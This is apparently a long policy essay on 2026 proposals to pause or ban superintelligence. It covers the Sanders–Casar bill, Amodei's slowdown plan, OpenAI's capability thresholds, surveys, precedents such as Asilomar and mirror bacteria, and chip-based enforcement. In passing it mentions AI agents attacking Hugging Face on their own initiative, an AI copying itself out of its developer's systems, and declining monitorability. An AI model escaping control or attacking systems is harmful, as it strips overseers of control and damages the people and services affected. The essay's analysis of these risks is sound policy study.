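In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

The permanent ban on superintelligence also covers systems that only match human abilities, which most writers would call AGI. The bill's official summary defines superintelligence to include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

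Sanders and Casar present the bill as a response to the control problem. Sanders asked in an interview whether people really want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar has said that the country must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Read literally, his slogan would permit a superintelligence that people could control, but the bill would ban that too because it defines what it bans by ability alone.

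This makes sense if Sanders and Casar think control is impossible, but they could also give another reason. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, and better methods of control could make it more useful to those people.

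Some of the bill's supporters inside AI companies give reasons that support only a delay. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the *current* path, and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Neither suggested that the problem had no solution. Although the bill's ban is permanent, a later Congress could repeal it.

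### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk from AI if slowing down gave them even one or two extra years before models become critically capable. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that the question was always what people would do with the extra time, and he still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for researchers.

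Amodei's statement is the clearest recent defence of the premise that more time would help. It resembles Bostrom's view that safety research speeds up once researchers have the systems they need to study. But the same reasoning could favour building the next model, which would reveal more. Amodei's argument requires today's models to be close enough to superintelligence to teach people how to control it, but far enough from it to be studied safely. That may be true in 2026, but he doesn't say how to tell when it stops being true.

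Two developments persuaded him. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, which he thinks could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a warning to the whole industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

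Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because passing laws takes time. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI soon did the same.

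Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, also endorsed the essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay products and some kinds of misuse, but it would not stop a system from escaping while its developers were still testing it.

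### Anthropic's six-week delay and its proposed speed limit

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

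Six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two he hoped for in September, and smaller experiments continue in the meantime. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company says it will wait longer if safety and security have not improved enough by January, though it will make that judgment itself.

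Amodei also wants legislation, and suggests five requirements for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or licensed outside organisation would test their models, and the authorities could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
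- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit the industry to about four generations of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 on the same assumption. During the wait, people could study the new model and use it for safety and security work.

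Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks even the longer wait is too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he argues that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He has a point, because limiting the number of generations does not limit how much each one improves on the last. A company might also get large gains from many models that each fall just short of "much more capable".

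Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, have the more basic objection that regulating models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then continue dangerously with official approval. Amodei's fifth requirement does depend on tests that can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and the lack of such tests is part of the control problem.

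Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI would bring great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If Amodei would, his objection is mainly that a pause is hard to enforce. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would not. In that case, Amodei's position depends heavily on his belief that people can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no argument for that belief in Amodei's essay.

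### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They treat human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei is mainly concerned with the speed of progress, whereas Altman and Brockman also propose a limit on how far it goes. They would let this limit rise over time, and Altman explained in a post, printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that it should rise as people become more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grow.

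Those who call for delay fear that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system just by no longer understanding it. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the most capable systems. People would also have to become more capable themselves or find a way to follow the systems' reasoning.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N words is

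exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower values are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and would use it alongside other tests.

Perplexity is hard to manipulate if the test text is new, and it changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it convenient for setting thresholds. But it compares models with one another, while the proposed limit is relative to people. A person's skill at guessing the next word also has little to do with their ability to supervise a machine. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss the most important change in a model, because developers can make it much better at long tasks by training it on those tasks after pretraining, without improving its general text prediction.

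To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, so it would carry the burden of proof, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it should. OpenAI wants the conditions for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which has declined as models have become more capable.

Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if building it meant giving up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. This is a conditional form of abandonment, because if control is unsolvable, a company that kept the promise would never build superintelligence, even if its leaders did not expect that when they made it.

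However, the promise takes effect only if OpenAI concludes that control cannot be achieved, and Altman and Brockman do not describe what evidence would persuade them. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, says in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the limit on intelligence, which has no number and is meant to rise, but too harsh on the thresholds, which could stop development if somebody enforced them strictly.

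### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest such sale in history. His first essay came while the company was preparing for the sale. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some people saw the essay as a marketing ploy, since a company that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising it. A slowdown could also help the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to catch up. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar charge about the United States, saying the real aim was to preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

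The most specific evidence concerns lobbying. Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, thinks Amodei's November essay is very good, but says Anthropic has used its influence to support only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei argues for nearly the opposite in his essay, with federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

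Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In November, Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, which is a less firm commitment than the one the company gave up nine months earlier.

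The November delay, however, seems to go beyond what the revised policy requires, since Amodei himself describes the leading companies as only a few months apart. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office had complained in September that no major company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to halt if its technology became unsafe. That complaint is harder to defend now, although companies give up little by delaying for weeks compared with what they would give up in a real halt.

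Many people with nothing to gain agree that the control problem is unsolved, so the companies' motives have little bearing on that question. Those motives matter more for predicting what the companies will do when a delay becomes expensive. Musk, for instance, signed the 2023 letter and founded xAI in the same year.

### When development could resume

The table lists nine calls for delay or a ban. The second column gives each author's or group's view of control, even where they also have other reasons.

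| Call | View of the control problem | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Nobody can reliably control the newest systems | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months, under rules that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| PauseAI, since 2023 | Unsolved | Training of the most powerful general systems | When people can build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
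| ControlAI, 2024 | Unsolved | Superintelligence | After at least 20 years, with new institutions and science |
| Stop AI, since 2024 | Nobody can prove lasting safety | AGI | Never |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Unsolved, and far beyond present understanding | Superintelligence, worldwide | No date |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Not yet shown to be solved | Superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
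| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | People cannot control superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people; for a time, other advanced AI | Never for the former; when an agency has rules in place for the latter |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Solvable with care and enough time | Use of a much stronger model to build the next; any model that fails safety standards | After 60 to 90 days or longer; when the model meets the standards |
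| OpenAI, November 2026 | Unsolved, and harder as understanding falls behind | Progress past each threshold | When developers demonstrate adequate safeguards |

None of these calls depends on a proof that control is impossible. Stop AI comes closest by demanding a guarantee that it thinks nobody can give. Sanders and Casar say humans cannot control superintelligence, but do not say whether they mean now or ever. Those who argue that control is impossible, such as Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen, are a small minority even among people who want to stop AI development.

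Some of the conditions for ending a delay could be met without any progress on control. A 90-day wait ends after 90 days unless a regulator extends it, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ends when officials have written rules, whether or not the rules are good. Such delays help only if someone uses the time well. The conditions in the 2025 statement and PauseAI's proposal, by contrast, require the problem of control to be solved.

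The calls are vaguer about who decides. The 2025 statement doesn't name anyone to determine whether scientists have reached a consensus, which matters because the field has never agreed on how dangerous AI is. Anthropic's January call leaves the judgment to Anthropic itself. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would provide an outside check, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

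### Pessimists who do not want delay

Some people do not support delay even though they think that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. Kurzweil opposes giving up AGI, and Haider recommends imperfect containment. They differ from the campaigners over what losing control would mean, or over how much imperfect control can achieve.

Other opponents of delay care mainly about competition. According to Romero, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A government with this view could agree that a superintelligence might be uncontrollable and still refuse to stop, if it feared a rival's superintelligence more than its own.

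### Surveys of researchers and the public

Open letters come from the people who feel most strongly, so surveys are a better guide to how common their views are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey by the research project AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, though only about 5% chose "much slower". Another 27% chose the current rate, and 38% chose a faster one.

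More researchers worried about control than wanted to slow down. In the same survey, 35% wanted slower progress, while 57% considered alignment harder than other problems in AI, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The totals are separate, so they don't show how often these views overlapped, but they suggest that many researchers thought alignment was difficult and saw no need to wait. The researchers answered in late 2023, before AI agents had attacked anyone on their own initiative, and many may have changed their minds since.

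*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and they differed over how important safety work is. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

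The public seems keener on waiting than researchers were. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% agreed with the institute's position and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combines people who would wait until superintelligence is proven safe and controllable with people who would never build it, so it doesn't show how many favour each. The institute commissioned the poll while campaigning for a ban, and most respondents had probably thought little about the subject before. Still, wording alone probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 64% and 5%.

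## Past cases in which a technology was delayed or given up

Public support for waiting matters only if societies can hold back a technology that some people badly want. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted in 2015 that they could do so for good, because nobody had ever permanently given up a general, multi-purpose technology. Grace is more optimistic in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), writing that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that people often slow valuable ones out of caution. The US drug regulator, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about 30 years, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. The two views are compatible because slowing a technology is much easier than giving it up.

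### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

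In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to restart most research on recombinant DNA, with precautions matched to the danger. For riskier experiments they wanted weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they kept a few kinds of experiment off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

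In 1974, scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months and used the time to agree on safeguards, as supporters of delaying AI hope would happen in a similar pause. But the conditions were unusually easy. A workable method of containment was already within reach, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference also kept germ warfare and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so participants mostly had to agree about laboratory accidents.

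### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. A few groups have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has produced evidence.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to use it to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same two conditions for developing superintelligence.

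Neither condition had been met in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint has otherwise largely held. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

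There has been little reason to edit embryos so far, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have healthy children by screening embryos instead. The breach also affected only a few children. A norm that one determined scientist can break may be good enough for gene editing, but not for a technology where one breach could cause a global catastrophe.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

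The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, so states that join formally give up these weapons. The convention has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it behind a civilian front called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

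For almost two decades, one of the world's two strongest military powers broke the ban on a huge scale while other countries had suspicions but no proof. Most states seem to have complied. That may be weak evidence that they can show restraint, however, because germs are slow and unpredictable weapons that can infect the attacker's own side. Grace wonders whether such weapons "just aren't useful".

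### Nuclear non-proliferation

Nuclear weapons were useful to the states that had them. Nobody managed to delay the first ones for long, although the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues persuaded journals to hold back research that might help Germany. The United States built the bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first, and later learned that the German project was far behind.

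The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire any. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. International inspectors check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The existing nuclear powers also kept building, and the world's stockpile rose from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

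The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have prevented a great deal of proliferation, though American promises to defend allies also gave many countries less reason to build their own bombs. It is a poor model for a ban on superintelligence because it came after nuclear weapons existed and allowed five countries to keep them. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, a ban would have to take effect before anyone built one.

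### Mirror-image bacteria since 2024

The closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things almost always use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and predators might fail to recognise it, and most antibiotics would probably not work on it, so it could spread through many species at once.

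*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Its 38 authors included several who had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, and Kate Adamala had worked towards one herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that the group had at first doubted the danger. The recommendation is more credible coming from researchers who gave up their own goal than it would be coming from outsiders.

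Governments and international bodies have since begun to respond. A UN scientific board called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March, and UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a global moratorium, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by co-hosts of a September 2026 meeting on the subject in Singapore.

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy notes that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. It does not restrict most purely computational research, and there is no binding global ban.

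In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It could help somebody make a mirror cell, though it isn't one itself. Scientists disagree about when research towards a mirror cell should stop, because the same techniques produce useful mirror-image drugs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the same difficulty in separating dangerous AI research from harmless research.

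In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that the world has to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They expect few reliable early warnings. They think some scientists may go ahead anyway, either because they reject warnings about the danger or because they believe they can control the result. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

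Almost all of this reasoning also applies to superintelligence, including the view that whoever wants to build it bears the burden of proof. But the incentives are very different. Scientists give up little by not making mirror bacteria, because mirror molecules alone would provide almost all the same benefits. The norm against making the bacteria is also almost untested. In 2024 the scientists who argued for it thought the capability was at least a decade away, so nobody could have broken it yet.

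### What AI Impacts found

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has looked for cases with stronger incentives. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study.

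They have investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up in each:

- *Geoengineering* to cool the planet might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented most of the necessary experiments.
- *Nuclear power* would have been worth $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year to countries that restricted or rejected it.
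- *Vaccine challenge trials*, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have saved $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. Medical ethics boards have long discouraged them.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that social norms backed by enforceable rules were a powerful restraint in these cases. Regulators were also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Restrictions on use also slowed development, since builders of nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer.

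Scientists have the most influence over a technology while it is young, but their taboos can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in about two years. Nobody has yet deployed geoengineering on a large scale.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its cases is who would have received the money. Cooling the planet could benefit almost everyone without making anyone rich, and a drug company would not necessarily have earned more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. If so, the companies and governments involved had much less incentive to proceed than the totals suggest. AI differs from these cases because companies can charge for it.

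### AI compared with the five cases

The table gives a rough judgement of each technology at the time people were deciding whether to hold back.

| Technology | Value to whoever builds it | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Agreement on the danger | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Uncertain then, very large later | Low | Dozens of laboratories | Moderate | Agreed safeguards |
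| Human cloning and heritable editing | Small so far | Low before a birth | Many clinics and laboratories | Broad | For editing, safety and public agreement |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Very low | Dozens of states | Broad | None |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high (military) | Fairly high | Dozens of states | Nearly universal | None for states that gave them up |
| Mirror bacteria | Almost none | Low | None yet | Strong among scientists who have studied them | Evidence that they are not severely dangerous |
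| Advanced AI | Very high (commercial and military) | Medium | A handful of companies | Disputed | Varies by proposal |

Of the five technologies, nuclear weapons are the closest to AI in value, and they are the one case where restraint only limited how many countries had the technology. There is less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about any of the five. Hiroshima left no doubt about what a nuclear bomb could do, but experts still disagree about whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic.

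An accident could change that. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite disasters and scandals from years or decades ago. The attack on Hugging Face has already had some of this effect by helping persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Public reactions are hard to steer, though. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason to have no nuclear reactors, when it was a reason to design them responsibly.

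AI is easier to restrict mainly because few companies can develop it. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a LessWrong post from 2023, points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and that the computing power for leading models is expensive and fairly easy to track. AI Impacts is less confident about detection, because a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Better methods could also reduce the computing power needed, allowing more actors to develop advanced AI. Whether inspectors could keep track of AI chips well enough is largely a technical question.

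Of the five technologies, only recombinant DNA was general-purpose like AI, and its pause was the shortest. This fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection to relinquishment. The objection is weaker against a ban that covers superintelligence but not narrow tools.

### Profit, military advantage and fear

None of the five technologies offered profits and military power on the scale that people expect from AI. Countries lost almost nothing by giving up cloning, but a country that gives up advanced AI might fall behind its rivals in nearly everything. On this view, past restraint shows only that people can give up a technology when they have little to gain from it.

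The reply is that the perceived danger is also greater and falls on the builders themselves. Grace argues that a machine likely to kill whoever builds it has no value to them, however profitable a safe version would be. She uses a simple game to show how this danger changes a race between two rivals. In an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone, so each side does best to build regardless of what the other does.

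Now suppose there is a 50% chance that building destroys everyone, a loss of 10 for each side. A side that builds alone either gains 9 or loses 11, for an average loss of 1, so it should hold back if its rival does. If its rival builds, it loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by holding back. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

With these payoffs, both sides should build if the risk is below 45%, and neither should if it is above 90%. Between those levels, each should do what the other does. The numbers are invented, and in them extinction is no worse than defeat. If extinction were ten times as bad as defeat, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%, so both sides holding back would make sense at a much smaller risk. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because once one side builds, the other does not increase the risk by building too.

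The reply therefore only partly succeeds. Fear can make restraint worthwhile for both sides even when the prize is enormous, but only if each believes the other is holding back. The decision-makers must also be afraid. Someone who sees AI mainly as a race to be won, as Trump does, has no reason to stop, however frightened other people are.

### What so few cases can show

These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever hold back a valuable technology. They cannot show how often attempts succeed, because researchers picked them for being promising or famous. One commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objected that its list of successes left out the failures, which tended to involve things that people can make in secret with few resources. Any such list would also miss cheating that was never discovered. If the Soviet Union had kept its biological weapons program secret,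 the Biological Weapons Convention would look like a better precedent than it is.

The record is also short. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* estimates that most known global pauses have lasted about 50 years, and treats them as useful evidence about a ban lasting a century but much weaker evidence about one lasting 1,000 years. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby in the 29 years since Dolly the sheep was announced. But even if the chance of a breach had been 10% each year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no breach in that time. A ban with a 10% chance of failing each year would probably break down within seven years.

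No company began building a nuclear reactor in the United States between 1978 and 2013, largely because regulation had made new ones uneconomic. Other industries kept growing during that time, and the country remained a democracy. This is some evidence against the fear that stopping AI for decades would require a global police state or leave the world stagnant. However, nuclear regulators could tolerate a few new plants because each added only a little to the total risk. AI Impacts points out that if a single AI system can endanger the whole world, equally effective regulation of AI would not be enough.

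## Whether a pause or a permanent halt could be enforced

If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, whoever enforces a halt has to find every project that might build such a system. Nearly all proposals for doing this focus on the specialised chips that companies use to train AI. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of these chips, and very few firms can make them. Governments can therefore use the chip supply to control AI development today, but this becomes less effective as better methods let people do the same training with fewer chips.

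### Why enforcement targets chips

Building an AI takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but computing power requires chips, which have to be made in a factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. The machines are also hard to buy secretly. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that investigators can trace a $400 million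 purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one.

The amount of hardware needed to train advanced AI also makes it difficult to violate a pause or halt in secret. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, at a Texas site larger than Central Park. He compares doing this in secret to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection.

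Anthropic is less confident, and warned in a June blog post that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Both views can be right, because a data centre of that size is difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference). Inspectors therefore have to establish what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

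*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year to establish whether chips are still in an authorised place, whether their buyers and renters are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for something prohibited. Avellar and Grunewald had US export controls in mind, but they think the checks could also help monitor a treaty. The weak point is chips that manufacturers have already sold, which are much harder to track than new ones, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

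### MIRI's Off Switch and draft treaty

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a plan with two parts. The "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can continue without risking catastrophe. The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a Halt possible. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to build the Off Switch now, even if they see no need for a Halt yet. The plan would go roughly as follows:

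1. Governments find out where the chips are, decide who has the authority to order a stop, and prepare ways to shut down dangerous systems quickly.
2. If there is an emergency, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers, they deal with that first.
3. They impose a short pause, lasting months or years. The United States might start alone if its lead is large enough, and use the time to negotiate. Otherwise it would have to stop at the same moment as China.
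4. The pause gives way to a moratorium lasting years or decades.

The Halt is formally a delay because it has a condition for ending, though it could outlast everyone who agreed to it. Much of the design had not been worked out in 2025. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions across all their scenarios, including who should control the switch, how many false alarms to tolerate, and how far AI could spread before a switch no longer worked.

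A good reason to start early is that some developments could weaken governments' control and then be hard to reverse. *The Closing Window* rates training that companies can spread over many sites as difficult to reverse, and the release of AI models that act autonomously as almost impossible to reverse.

MIRI researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check that members comply, and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI.

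The treaty limits each training run to 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. An H100, a common AI chip that costs about $30,000, can do very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in practice. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips did only that many, five months of training would use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than a thousand times the limit. But 64 H100s, costing about $2 million, could reach the limit in six months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch clusters that a small company could afford, not just a few giant sites.

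Restrictions on research are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan all inputs and outputs of monitored AI models for signs of forbidden work. This would give high confidence in compliance only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips. A developer could use a secret data centre to find better algorithms and then train models with them. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher acknowledged that some of the verification methods might not be feasible.

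### The hardwired pause

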